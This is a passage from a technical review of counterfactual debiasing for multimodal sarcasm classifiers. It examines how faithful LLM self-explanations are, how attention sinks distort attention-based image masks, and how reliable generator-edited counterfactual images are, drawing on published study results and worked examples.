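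Separating core words from context is hard partly because a word can be both. "Extra" is essential to what the fan is saying, but the model may also wrongly associate it with sarcasm. Masking the word hides that bias, while leaving it in keeps some of the evidence that the counterfactual input is meant to remove.

### Asking again without the important words

One way to test a model's split between core words and context is to hide the words it calls decisive and ask the question again. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, told models to redact a text so that nobody could determine its sentiment. They then showed each model its own redacted text in a new session and let it answer "unknown". If the model still answered "positive" or "negative", it had failed to redact something it relied on.

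Results varied by model and task. On movie reviews, Falcon-40B was the best at redacting, while Mistral-7B was by far the best at listing the important words. Llama2-70B listed them poorly for reviews but well on two of the other three tasks.

A new session is essential when asking the model about the edited text. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) reports tests in which a model's answer about an edited text changed significantly when the original answer and the editing instructions were still in the conversation. A model that has just read "make this positive" may call the result positive for that reason alone.

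In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) ran a similar test on tweets with two sizes of Tulu-2, a model based on Llama-2. Like Wu and colleagues, they had the model list the important words and then replaced those words with placeholders. This changed the predicted sentiment for only 21.6% of tweets with the smaller model and 23.4% with the larger one. When the models wrote the redacted text themselves, the prediction changed for 7.4% and 12.5% of tweets.

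These percentages make the models look worse than they are. A model that has lost all the evidence may just repeat its old label, which Doi and colleagues count as a failure. Their test with a single word is more informative because it has a benchmark. They measure a word's influence as the drop in the probability of the predicted label when a placeholder replaces the word:

influence of w = P(label | text) − P(label | text without w)

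Hiding the most influential word changed the smaller model's prediction in 34.2% of tweets, and hiding the word that the model itself named changed it in 12.4%. So even when one word was decisive, the model often named a different one. Training on the measured words raised the smaller model's success rate from 21.6% to 45.1% when it could list any number of words.

Both Tulu-2 models are old and small, and newer ones probably do better, but the experiment suggests that measuring how much each word affects the prediction can work better than asking a model which words matter. Measuring takes one extra prediction per word, which is practical for a tweet. It would also catch "weather", as long as researchers don't assume that the most influential words are the core content, since a word can have a large influence because the model is biased.

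The redaction test has the same ambiguity when it is used for debiasing. Madsen and colleagues count a confident answer after redaction as a failure, but a context-only counterfactual is supposed to produce such answers because they reveal the bias. If a model classifies "nothing says ___ like ___" as sarcastic, either the mask missed some core content or the model is biased, and the model's answer doesn't show which. If people can also detect the sarcasm in the masked text, some of the core content is still there.

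### Edits that should only just change the answer

Edited counterfactuals also test whether a model can identify what drives its own predictions. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to change an input so that they would give the opposite answer.

The researchers built three small datasets that contain every possible combination of a few features. In the income task, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 from their age (17 to 96) and education (24 levels), which gives 1,920 combinations. The other tasks involve house prices and heart disease. Each model had already made a prediction for every combination, so the researchers could look up whether an edit worked and which smaller edits would have worked. These predictions came from separate conversations, so the request for an edit couldn't influence them.

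Validity is the share of edits that work:

validity = edits that produce the requested answer / all edits

To measure the size of an edit, Mayne and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's full range and take the average over all p features:

d(z, z′) = (1/p) × Σ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / rangeₖ

Excess distance is how much further the model went than it needed to, and they average it over the valid edits:

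excess distance = d(original, edit) − d(original, nearest input with the requested answer)

Suppose a model predicts a low income for a 30-year-old, and the smallest change that would flip its prediction is raising the age to 35. If the model suggests 40 and leaves education unchanged, its edit has a distance of (10/79)/2, or about 0.06. The nearest valid input, at age 35, is about 0.03 away, so the excess distance is about 0.03.

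When the models could edit freely, average validity on the income task was 97.14%, but many edits were much too large. OpenAI's o3 overshot by 0.16 on the income task and by 0.50 on heart disease, which is half the largest possible distance. When it had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, 46% of the time it chose the largest house in the dataset, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors.

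The researchers then asked for the smallest edit that would change the answer and explained how they measured distance. Average validity on the income task fell to 36.30%, with models ranging from 10.26% (DeepSeek-R1 70B) to 67.08% (Claude Sonnet 3.7). The average was about 20% on house prices and 27% on heart disease. The valid edits were now close to minimal, but most edits were too small to change the answer.

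Mayne and colleagues tested whether edits fail because the boundary between a model's two answers moves with small changes in wording, which would make it impossible to predict which edits will cross it. They wrote the income question in 50 ways and ran Llama 3.3 70B on all of them, with some randomness in its answers. The predictions varied only in a narrow band near the boundary, and 91.4% of the failed edits failed under all 50 wordings. If an unstable boundary had caused the failures, many of those edits should have worked under at least one wording. The result seems convincing for Llama on the income task, but they didn't repeat the test with other models or tasks.

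Trouble with the distance formula doesn't explain the best models' failures either. Given four options, o3 picked the closest one every time. More likely, the models don't try to predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces and found that it compared distances correctly but treated the boundary as belonging to some other model. Telling the model to predict its own answers raised validity on house prices only from 21.44% to 23.34%.

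Training might help more. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers, using tests that had already shown the true effects. Both models improved substantially, even on a kind of test they had not been trained on.

### Larger models and more human-looking edits

A newer study, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. It tested ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models edited movie reviews to reverse their sentiment, and passages to change whether a given statement follows from them. The study measured faithfulness by the flip rate, the share of edits that change the model's own answer when it is given the edited text separately.

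On average, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points each time the model size doubled, but the increase leveled off in larger models. On reviews, LLaMA's flip rate rose from 3% at 1 billion parameters to 80% at 8 billion, but was only 82% at 70 billion. The two models that Wu and colleagues debias have about 4 and 7 billion parameters, in the range where size makes a lot of difference.

Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a rationale-guided prompt, in which the model first lists the words that caused its answer and then changes only words from that list. This is close to the text step in *Beyond Spurious Signals*, except that the model rewrites the words instead of hiding them. The table shows flip rates for the Qwen-2.5 models, in percent.

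| Model size | Reviews, plain prompt | Reviews, rationale-guided | Statements, plain prompt | Statements, rationale-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 16.6 | 11.6 | 52.8 | 55.4 |
| 3B | 21.6 | 28.6 | 55.4 | 71.9 |
| 7B | 64.8 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 85.4 |
| 14B | 80.9 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 83.8 |
| 32B | 92.0 | 82.4 | 94.7 | 90.3 |
| 72B | 94.0 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 92.0 |

To see whether the edits look human, the researchers used passages in which people had already marked the evidence for the label:

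precision = edits inside the marked evidence / all edits

The rationale-guided prompt had the highest precision of three prompting methods in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on reviews, precision rose from 42.5% to 60.2% while the flip rate fell by almost ten points, which means the edits looked better to a human reader but showed less accurately what the model relied on.

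Kalyvas and colleagues' conclusion that listing the words first lowers faithfulness is too strong as a general claim. The rationale-guided prompt had a lower flip rate than the plain prompt for all the Qwen models with at least 14 billion parameters, but it had a higher one in 11 of the 20 combinations and a slightly higher average (62.9% against 61.8%). Its average was lower than that of a prompt that keeps the model's original answer in the conversation while the model writes the edit (65.4%). The safer conclusion is that edits can become more human-looking without becoming more faithful.

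### Why the two studies differ

Validity and flip rate measure almost the same thing, and the gap between a flip rate above 90% and a validity of 36% comes mostly from differences between the tasks. To reverse a review, a model can replace "dull" with "engaging", and nearly any competent classifier will then change its answer. This edit requires only knowledge of what praise looks like, not knowledge of the model itself. The free edits in the tables were just as easy, and their validity was also above 90%.

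Kalyvas and colleagues asked for minimal edits, but they measured size by how much of the text changed and how similar its overall meaning stayed. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" in a long review counts as a small edit because it changes only one word, even though it reverses the sentiment completely. In a table, a small edit changes the input only slightly, so the model has to identify where its answer changes. Nobody can check every possible edit of a review, so the smallest one that would have worked is unknown.

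The findings about model size are also compatible. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its results, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and the results for reviews change little above that size.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a similar pattern with a different test, which measured whether a model's explanation of one answer helped other models predict its answer to a similar question. Explanations from larger Qwen 3 models helped more, but closed models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed no clear trend with size. Across 18 models, the explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This is one reason to let the model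 being debiased do the splitting. However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

A low flip rate isn't always bad for debiasing. If an edit makes a sarcastic post sincere and the model still classifies it as sarcastic, the edit is a useful example even though the prediction didn't change, because it exposes an error that training should correct. The flip rate matters when researchers use edits to learn which words a model relies on, which they need to know before choosing a cue to target.

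### From text to posts with images

Both studies used only text. Mayne and colleagues turned their tables into sentences, and Kalyvas and colleagues used written passages. Their percentages therefore don't apply to posts with images, and neither do their measures of distance, because counting changed words doesn't measure how much a photo has changed.

The weakness in self-prediction probably carries over to multimodal models. They usually contain a language model that processes the text and writes the answer, and adding an image gives the model no obvious way to learn what drives its own predictions. Multimodal models also need a fresh context, because a model that has just helped to hide a word in a post could be influenced by that conversation whether or not the post has a photo.

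Images also add errors, because they can change which words are core content. Suppose someone posts "right on time" above a photo of a departure board full of delayed trains. The words are sarcastic only because of the board. If the model misreads the board as showing normal service, it treats "right on time" as filler and leaves the words in the context.

Wu and colleagues split the text with the image in view but measure the bias of the remaining words without it. This can cause errors even if the model reads the image correctly. The word "weather" may be core content above a photo of a flood but incidental above a photo of a wedding. If the word stays in the context, the prediction from the text alone can't distinguish these cases.

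## Errors in choosing which part of an image to mask

An image isn't already divided into units the way text is divided into words, so a method that masks the core content has to select which pixels belong to it. Wu and colleagues select them using the model's attention, the weights that control how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. This works if the highest weights fall on the content that should determine the answer, but in many models they fall on a few patches of background.

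### What attention measures

A multimodal model stores every word and every image patch as a token with a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. When the model writes a word, each layer updates the current hidden state with information from earlier tokens. The layer computes a query for the current position, and a key and a value for each earlier token. The better a token's key matches the query, the higher its attention weight:

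weight of token j = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σ exp(q·kₙ/√d)

Here q is the query, kⱼ is the key of token j, d is the dimension of these vectors, and the sum runs over all available tokens n, so the weights add up to 1. The layer multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds the results. It does this in several attention heads in parallel.

An attention map shows one word's weights for the image patches, arranged in the shape of the image. Ideally, the highest weights for the word "bird" are on the patches that show the bird. The map is an incomplete record of what the model used, because a token's contribution also depends on its value. If the value is close to zero, the token adds almost nothing, however high its weight.

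### From attention to a mask

Wu and colleagues turn attention into a mask in seven steps:

1. They ask the model to analyse the image without naming the task.
2. They take the attention weights from each word of the answer to each patch, using three layers just before the last one.
3. For each patch, they add up the weights over all heads and words.
4. They rescale the totals to run from 0 to 1.
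5. They multiply the result by a constant to make the strongest regions stand out.
6. They smooth the values so that neighbouring patches don't differ too sharply.
7. They enlarge the grid to the size of the image and blend the mask into the photo.

The formula for the third step is:

φ(i, j) = Σₕ Σₘ A(h, m, t), with t = j + P(i − 1)

A(h, m, t) is the weight that head h gives to patch t when the model writes word m. The patch is in row i and column j, and each row has P patches. (Their pseudocode averages the weights instead of adding them, but the rescaling removes that difference.)

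In a toy example, the earlier photo of a departure board full of delayed trains is divided into nine patches. The board is in the centre patch, a traveller stands in the patch below it, and the rest show wall and floor. The model has one head and writes two words, "board" and "traveller". For "board", the weight is 0.42 on the board and 0.02 on every other patch. For "traveller", it is 0.22 on the traveller and 0.02 on every other patch. The totals are 0.44 for the board, 0.24 for the traveller and 0.04 for each of the other seven patches.

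Rescaling turns these totals into 1, 0.5 and 0, and multiplying by a contrast factor of 1.2 gives 1.2, 0.6 and 0. In this example, smoothing gives each patch half its own value plus half the average of the patches directly above, below and beside it. Each cell of the table shows the total attention, followed by the final mask value.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.04 → 0.00 | 0.04 → 0.20 | 0.04 → 0.00 |
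| Middle | 0.04 → 0.20 | 0.44 → 0.68 | 0.04 → 0.20 |
| Bottom | 0.04 → 0.15 | 0.24 → 0.50 | 0.04 → 0.15 |

The mask is strongest on the board, as it should be. But if the last step blends the photo with plain grey, a mask value of 0.68 leaves about a third of the board's contrast, and the model may still be able to read the delays. The tiny grid exaggerates this problem, because smoothing would weaken the mask less on a board that covered many patches, but small objects in real images have the same problem. Wu and colleagues describe the mask in the Jongin post as covering part of the face only "lightly".

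### Why the mask can miss the core content

The toy mask also half covers the traveller, who is irrelevant to whether the trains are late. With a neutral prompt, the mask covers whatever stands out in a photo, and people usually do. This worked well in the equality post, where the mask covered the headline and left a plain studio background. In the Jongin post, the mask covered a face, which probably doesn't determine whether the text is sarcastic.

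Wu and colleagues cite *Attention Prompting on Image for Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) to justify the neutral prompt, but that paper's method does nearly the opposite, building its heatmap from the user's question. It does so because earlier methods ignored the question, which made models worse at following it.

The prompt that Wu and colleagues print isn't fully neutral either. It includes the text of the post and a request for visual elements that agree with or contradict that text, which probably helps to find what makes a post sarcastic. The model must also list context elements, such as background patterns, and this is a bigger problem because the formula adds up attention over every word of the answer. When the model writes "plain grey wall" in that list, its attention to the wall is included in the total, so the mask covers some of the context that it should leave visible. Adding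 up attention over only the words in the list of main elements would be an easy improvement.

A hallucinated word can also misplace the mask. If the model mentions a bird that isn't there, its attention for the word "bird" still falls on some patches, likely those showing the cue that caused the hallucination, such as a feeder. The mask would then hide the feeder, and the context-only prediction couldn't reveal the bias that the feeder causes.

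Summing attention over all the heads also blurs the map. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that three heads are enough to locate a named object. The sum mixes these three with many that do other things.

The choice of layers matters too. Song and Yoo (2026), in *SAGE*, gave models different prompts about the same photo and compared the patches that received the most attention. In the early and final layers, these were largely the same whatever the prompt. In the middle layers, attention moved to the menu board for a question about the price of an espresso and to the clock for a question about the time. This suggests that a method that uses layers near the end may select patches unrelated to the question, and Qwen2-VL was one of the models they analysed. However, the boundary isn't sharp, since the fixed pattern in LLaVA-1.5 was weakest at layer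 24 of 32, which is already fairly late. Wu and colleagues don't report a comparison of layers.

### Attention sinks

*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) investigates image patches that receive high attention although they are unrelated to the current word. In LLaVA-1.5, these patches stay in the same places whether the word is "knife" or "cup". Language models similarly give a large share of their attention to some text tokens that carry little meaning, such as the marker at the start of the input. These tokens are called "attention sinks".

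The researchers compared the hidden states of relevant and irrelevant patches. The irrelevant ones had extremely large values in a few positions, and the start marker had large values in the same positions. In LLaVA-1.5-7B these are positions 1415 and 2533. Kang and colleagues used them to define a score:

s(x) = the largest |x[d]| among the sink positions d / √(mean of all x[n]²)

Here x is a patch's hidden state. A patch with a score of at least 20 is called a visual sink. In a sample of 100 questions about images, the high-attention patches split clearly into two groups by this score.

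Kang and colleagues then blocked attention from text to sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B and tested the model on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether objects are in a photo. Performance barely changed, whereas blocking the same number of random patches lowered it significantly. They acknowledge that this comparison is flawed, because blocking attention puts the model in an unusual state and because they drew new random patches at every layer. But they also measured each patch's contribution, which depends on its value as well as its attention weight, and found that sinks contributed much less than other patches.

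Sinks are less likely than the average patch to be on an object, but some are. On Pascal-VOC, a set of photos with outlined objects, 90.5% of sinks were in the background, compared with 82.9% of all patches. On COCO the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the sinks themselves are already very similar across images before the language model processes them.

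Kang and colleagues reasoned that the model could make better use of the attention that goes to sinks. In each head that focuses on the image, they took 60% of the attention on sinks, including sinks in the text, and shared it among the other patches in proportion to their existing weights:

new weight of patch j = aⱼ + Ω × aⱼ / Σ aₙ

Here aⱼ is the old weight, Ω is the attention taken from the sinks, and the sum covers all patches that aren't sinks. The method selects heads that give at least 20% of their attention to the image and put most of that on ordinary patches. Without this selection, the model couldn't produce usable answers.

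The change improved all six models they tested on every benchmark, but often only slightly. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, rose from 62.0% to 63.5%, and the share of its captions with an invented object fell from 45.0% to 43.2%. For Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the models that Wu and colleagues debias, GQA accuracy rose from 64.5% to 64.7% and the share of such captions fell from 30.5% to 30.1%. The largest gains were on MMVP, a test with pairs of images that a common vision encoder confuses, where LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 3.3% to 9.3% and Qwen2-VL-7B from 52.1% to 55.6%.

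More recent evidence suggests that sinks don't deprive the image of attention. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied ten newer models and found that a visual sink's key vector points in nearly the same direction as that of the text sink. When they edited the keys to remove this similarity, most of the visual sink's attention went back to the text sink. In the four models where the edit worked as intended, accuracy changed by at most three points. Forcing the freed attention onto the image raised attention to the relevant object by up to 2.6 times but didn't improve accuracy. These results are hard to reconcile with the gains Kang and colleagues report, although the models and benchmarks differ.

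According to both studies, a model can answer well while its attention map is misleading, which makes the map unreliable for choosing what to mask. In seven of Zhang and colleagues' ten models, sinks held 24% to 81% of the attention within the image at the layer where they were strongest. In the four models where the edit worked, the patch with the most attention was never on the object in question before the edit, and was on it in 16% to 72% of images afterward. Zhang and colleagues also cropped images to the window with the most attention, which was a third of the image's width and height. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the crop missed the object 78% of the time with the original map and 10% with the cleaned one.

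These figures come mostly from V\*, a benchmark about small details in large photos, so they may be worse than they would be for a typical Twitter image. Zhang and colleagues didn't test either of the models that Wu and colleagues debias, but Kang and colleagues found the sink pattern in Qwen2-VL-7B. The problem may be smaller for InternVL2.5-4B, since sinks held only 2% of the attention within the image in the related InternVL3-8B.

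A variation on the departure board example shows how a sink affects the mask. Both words now also have a weight of 0.42 on the top-right patch, which is blank wall, and everything else stays the same.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.04 → 0.00 | 0.04 → 0.30 | 0.84 → 0.60 |
| Middle | 0.04 → 0.10 | 0.44 → 0.34 | 0.04 → 0.30 |
| Bottom | 0.04 → 0.08 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.04 → 0.08 |

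The mask is now strongest on the blank wall, and the board keeps about two-thirds of its contrast. The board's total attention is still 0.44, but rescaling sets the highest total to 1, so a single sink shrinks all the other values. Real sinks can be much stronger. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they received on average 1,259 times the attention they would get if the model spread it evenly. Next to such a sink, a patch with 50 times the even share would get a mask value of about 0.04.

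Removing the sinks before rescaling would help, but the filter has to suit the model. Zhang and colleagues found that the overall size of the hidden state identifies sinks well in some model families but does worse than chance in another. Kang and colleagues' score instead uses particular positions in the hidden state, but those also change from model to model. The direction of the key worked in all seven models with strong sinks.

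Some high-attention patches also affect the model's output. In the Gemma-4 models, removing the sinks changed the output more and didn't make the attention map less noisy. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) describes sinks that arise in the vision encoder and carry broad information about the foreground or background. Masking the pixels under such a patch wouldn't remove that information, because it comes from many parts of the image.

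### What the mask itself does to the prediction

Even a perfectly placed mask may change a model's prediction for reasons unrelated to the content it hides, because a photo with a grey or blurred area differs from most of the images the model has seen in training. Researchers call this missingness bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) gives a medical example in which masking unimportant parts of a scan makes a model more likely to answer "healthy", although the tumour is still visible.

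According to *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), black areas, noise and blur can all cause this, because a model can associate the masking pattern itself with a label. The paper recommends dropping the tokens instead, though the SpurLens tests suggest this has side effects too. The shape of the mask also matters. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), masking random regions on a fine 56-by-56 grid sometimes caused a severe drop in performance compared with a 16-by-16 grid.

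Wu and colleagues' image counterfactual is especially unusual because they also mask the text of the post. The model has to classify a partly covered photo with no text as sarcastic or not. Suppose it gives "not sarcastic" 70% for any such input, and gives each label 50% for a particular unmasked post. Subtracting 40% of the masked prediction leaves 0.22 for "not sarcastic" and 0.38 for "sarcastic", or 37% and 63% after rescaling. The model now classifies the post as sarcastic, although nothing in its context indicated sarcasm.

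Wu and colleagues choose what share to subtract by testing different values on validation data, which limits the harm. But these tests can't separate the effect of the mask from that of the context. Masking random regions in many photos and averaging the change in the predictions would estimate the mask's own effect.

### Testing whether a mask is right

One test compares the mask with an outline drawn by a person. The usual measure is intersection over union:

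IoU = area inside both the mask and the outline / area inside at least one of them

*Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports an average of only 5.74% for attention rollout, a method that combines attention across layers. *LOCUS* (2026) uses two simpler measures: the share of attention inside a box around the evidence, and whether the patch with the most attention is in that box. The second measure would reveal a strong attention sink.

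Agreement with human labels can also be partly unrelated to the image. *Visual-Redundancy-Controlled Parallel Decoding for Diffusion-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared the final-layer attention of pairs of words in image captions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the attention overlapped by 0.148 more for two words in the same phrase than for two words in different phrases. The difference was still 0.073 with an unrelated photo, so about half of it didn't depend on what the photo showed, and only the rest suggests that the attention follows the objects in the photo.

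An outline shows where an object is, but not whether the model used it. To test whether it did, researchers delete the outlined region and check whether the answer changes more often than after deleting a random region of the same size. *AnswerMap* (2026) reports this test for Qwen3-VL-4B, with an eighth of each image replaced by grey. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that changed. TextVQA's questions are about writing in photos.

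| Region deleted | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Highest attention, last layer | 18.3 | 4.2 |
| Highest attention, best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Highest score when covering one cell at a time | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Highest score from AnswerMap | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Random | 8.2 | 4.5 |

Attention maps did better than random deletion on TextVQA but not on GQA, and choosing the best layer hardly helped. AnswerMap does much better by showing the model one horizontal or vertical strip of the image at a time and asking whether it contains the relevant thing. It then scores each cell by multiplying the probabilities for its row and column. The poor result for attention may come partly from attention sinks, which are strong in this model, and the comparison doesn't include an attention map cleaned of them.

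Attention can select the right regions to mask if a model learns to locate the evidence. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) trained a component to do this. Masking the regions that the component attended to cut accuracy on V\* from 83.8% to 36.5%, while random masking cut it only to 77.7%. Song and Yoo also compared chosen regions with random ones, but they boosted attention to the regions instead of masking them. Boosting regions chosen with the help of a separate vision model raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on TextVQA from 44.0% to 54.6%, while boosting random regions of the same size lowered it to 43.1%.

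Deletion tests work best with small regions, because a large mask adds more of the missingness bias described above. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) limits its deletions for this reason. Trusting an attention map because it looks well focused probably doesn't work, though it takes less compute than a deletion test. In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026), two measures of attention structure had almost no correlation with whether the answer was right (0.001 and −0.012).

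For debiasing, a deletion test has the same ambiguity as measuring a word's influence, because a region that changes the answer may be either core content or a misleading cue. If a mug makes the model answer "sarcastic", a mask on the mug passes the test whether or not the mug is relevant to the sarcasm. Checking accuracy over many images helps to distinguish the two. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, masking the regions that matter for the task lowered performance, while masking misleading regions often left it unchanged or improved it. Human outlines would also help, but for sarcasm people would have to mark whatever in the photo clashes with the text, which is harder than outlining a dog.

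Wu and colleagues report none of these tests for their masks. They show two masked photos and acknowledge that attention may not reliably find the spurious regions. The accuracy gains from their simplest correction can't replace such a test, because subtracting a masked prediction can raise accuracy just by shifting the balance between labels.

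## Errors in images edited to show something different

An edited counterfactual has to show something new, which is harder than hiding part of a photo. A model generates either an edit instruction ("change the tiger from orange to green") or a new caption for the altered scene, and an image generator uses that text to produce the image. The new label usually comes from the same text, so it may not match the image.

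Wang and colleagues use both methods. For most of their tasks, they fill in a template. With the template for legs, they tell Gemini to give the animal an exact number of legs, all clearly visible, and to preserve the background, lighting and camera angle. For spatial relations, a language model rewrites the caption, replacing only the relation between two objects with whichever one sounds most unnatural. "A mug on a table" might become "a mug under a table", and Gemini edits the image to match.

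### Four ways to get a five-legged dog wrong

Suppose a pipeline needs a picture of a five-legged dog to teach a model to count legs instead of assuming there are four. The pipeline starts with a photo of a dog on a lawn.

The model may misdescribe the source image. For example, if a bush hides one of the dog's legs, the model may report four legs, because dogs usually have four, when only three are visible. If it then writes the instruction "add one leg", the generator produces a dog with four visible legs, but the label is "five". An instruction that states the final number, like the template above, avoids this mistake.

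The generator may also fail to make the edit. For example, given an image of a dog with four legs and an instruction to give it five, the generator may return a dog with four legs, perhaps in a slightly different pose. The pipeline still stores the new image with the label "five".

In a third case, the edit gives the dog five legs but also replaces the lawn with a studio floor. The label is correct, and the picture may still be useful for practising counting. But it no longer works as a counterfactual, because if a model answers differently for the original and edited pictures, the change of floor could be the reason.

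Finally, the label may not fit even when the generator follows the instruction and changes nothing else. The fifth leg might overlap another one, so people count four or can't decide. Spatial labels have a similar problem, since a mug "behind" a laptop may also be to its left, and a multiple-choice question may offer both answers.

Comparing the label with the finished picture would catch the hidden leg, the missing edit and the overlapping legs, but catching the studio floor requires comparing the finished picture with the original.

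### How many edits people accept

Wang and colleagues had people check 936 images that Gemini had edited. Two annotators separately answered the task's multiple-choice question about each image without knowing the intended answer. The researchers kept an image only if both annotators chose that answer and found its quality good enough.

| What the edit changed | Candidates | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
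|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs | 302 | 110 | 36.4% |
| Spatial relation | 208 | 80 | 38.5% |
| Direction an object faces | 158 | 80 | 50.6% |
| Colour of an animal | 135 | 120 | 88.9% |
| Shape of a traffic sign | 133 | 120 | 90.2% |
| All | 936 | 510 | 54.5% |

The annotators rejected the other 426 images because they had the wrong number of legs, were blurred, badly cropped or ambiguous, or had visible editing seams. Wang and colleagues don't give separate counts for these reasons, so 63.6% is an upper limit on the share of leg edits with the wrong number of legs, and the true share could be much lower.

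The accepted totals also seem to have been set by the study's cap of 40 images per possible answer, since the accepted and ordinary images together reach exactly that number in every task. The acceptance percentages are still roughly right if the researchers stopped checking once they had enough images, but too low if they counted surplus good images as rejected.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the low rates may reflect generators' tendency to produce familiar things, but that can't be the whole explanation. The annotators accepted nearly all the colour edits, even though a green tiger is about as unfamiliar as a five-legged one. Recolouring an animal doesn't change its outline, whereas adding a leg or moving a mug means redrawing part of the scene and filling in whatever was behind it. It is also harder to misread a colour than the number of legs.

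The audit probably misses many unintended changes because the annotators did not see the original images. They had to confirm that an edit preserved the object's identity and looked realistic, but they saw only the edited image, the question and the answer options. They could hardly have noticed, for example, that a lawn had become a studio floor.

Even so, the audit reveals a problem for pipelines that edit counts or positions without checking the results. With these prompts and this generator, most of the leg and position edits would have been unsuitable, compared with about one in ten of the colour and shape edits. Xu and colleagues also had to discard poor images by hand when they swapped people for bears.

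### Whether strong priors stop generators from drawing unusual things

Image generators also have priors from training, which could explain why they draw four legs when instructed to draw five. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation with 14 image generators. The title refers to Bertrand Russell's turkey, which learns to expect food whenever the farmer appears and is then killed for Thanksgiving.

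Their benchmark has 1,092 scenarios, mostly based on school science, and each has three prompts. In one, the ordinary prompt asks for a person wading in a swimming pool. The second prompt says that water has infinitely strong surface tension and describes the result, a person standing on the water. The third gives only the changed law, so the generator has to work out the result. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the scenarios, and five of the researchers reviewed 3,000 of them and kept 36.4%.

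Two multimodal models scored every picture from 0 to 1, mainly on whether it showed the required result. The table lists the average scores Qwen3-VL-235B gave to some of the generators. The first three generators are closed models, and the rest are open.

| Generator | Ordinary scene | Changed law, result described | Changed law only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
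| Seedream 5.0 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| BAGEL | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

The middle column is the most relevant to edited counterfactuals, because an edit instruction normally describes the result. Gemini-3-Pro, the other judge, gave the closed generators higher scores in that column (0.76 for Nano Banana Pro), but it also scored every generator lower on counterfactual scenes than on ordinary ones. Part of the drop comes from the scoring rules, which set a counterfactual score to zero whenever the generator scored below 0.5 on the ordinary version of the same scene. This rule affects weak generators most. Newer generators probably do better.

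Lei and colleagues argue that stronger priors hinder counterfactual drawing, an effect they call "prior lock-in". Their main example is Qwen-Image, which scored higher than FLUX.2-dev on ordinary scenes (0.837 to 0.815, averaged over five runs) but lower when the prompt described a counterfactual result (0.338 to 0.425).

This is weak evidence because, across all 14 generators, those that draw ordinary scenes well also tend to draw counterfactual scenes well, and the four closed models lead on both. A high score on ordinary scenes also reflects general drawing skill, so it doesn't measure how strong a generator's priors are.

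There is better evidence for the more modest claim that priors interfere. All ten open generators scored higher when the researchers replaced the names of key objects or attributes with descriptions, as one might write "a large, round, ribbed orange vegetable" for "pumpkin". The gains ranged from 0.01 to 0.09, with the largest for FLUX.2-dev (0.42 to 0.51). Avoiding the name should help if the name triggers the usual picture. The open generators also scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on pairs of things that often appear together, but only 0.80 to 0.90 on rare pairs.

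But the generators' difficulty following rules seems to be a bigger problem than their priors, and Lei and colleagues reach the same conclusion. In another test, the ten open generators had to apply simple rules to abstract symbols. FLUX.2-dev scored 0.53 when the rules matched the real world and 0.52 when they didn't, and Qwen-Image scored 0.40 on both. These generators are bad at following rules even when no prior conflicts with them. An edit instruction should therefore describe the visible result and not leave the generator to infer it.

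All of these pictures were drawn from text alone. Image editing also uses the source photo, which makes it easier to keep the scene the same. But the photo shows four legs, so copying too much of it preserves the number of legs that the edit should change.

### Changes that nobody asked for

Small differences in a prompt's wording can determine what an edit changes. *Causal-Adapter* (2026) gives examples from null-text inversion, an older editing method for generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step. Given a photo and a prompt describing it, the method works backwards to noise from which the generator would recreate the photo. It then changes one word of the prompt and runs the generator forwards from that noise.

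With one description of a photo, changing the age word to "old" failed, but changing it to "aged" worked. The reverse happened with another description of the same photo. In another example, changing the age word to "old" also gave a man glasses with one description but not with another.

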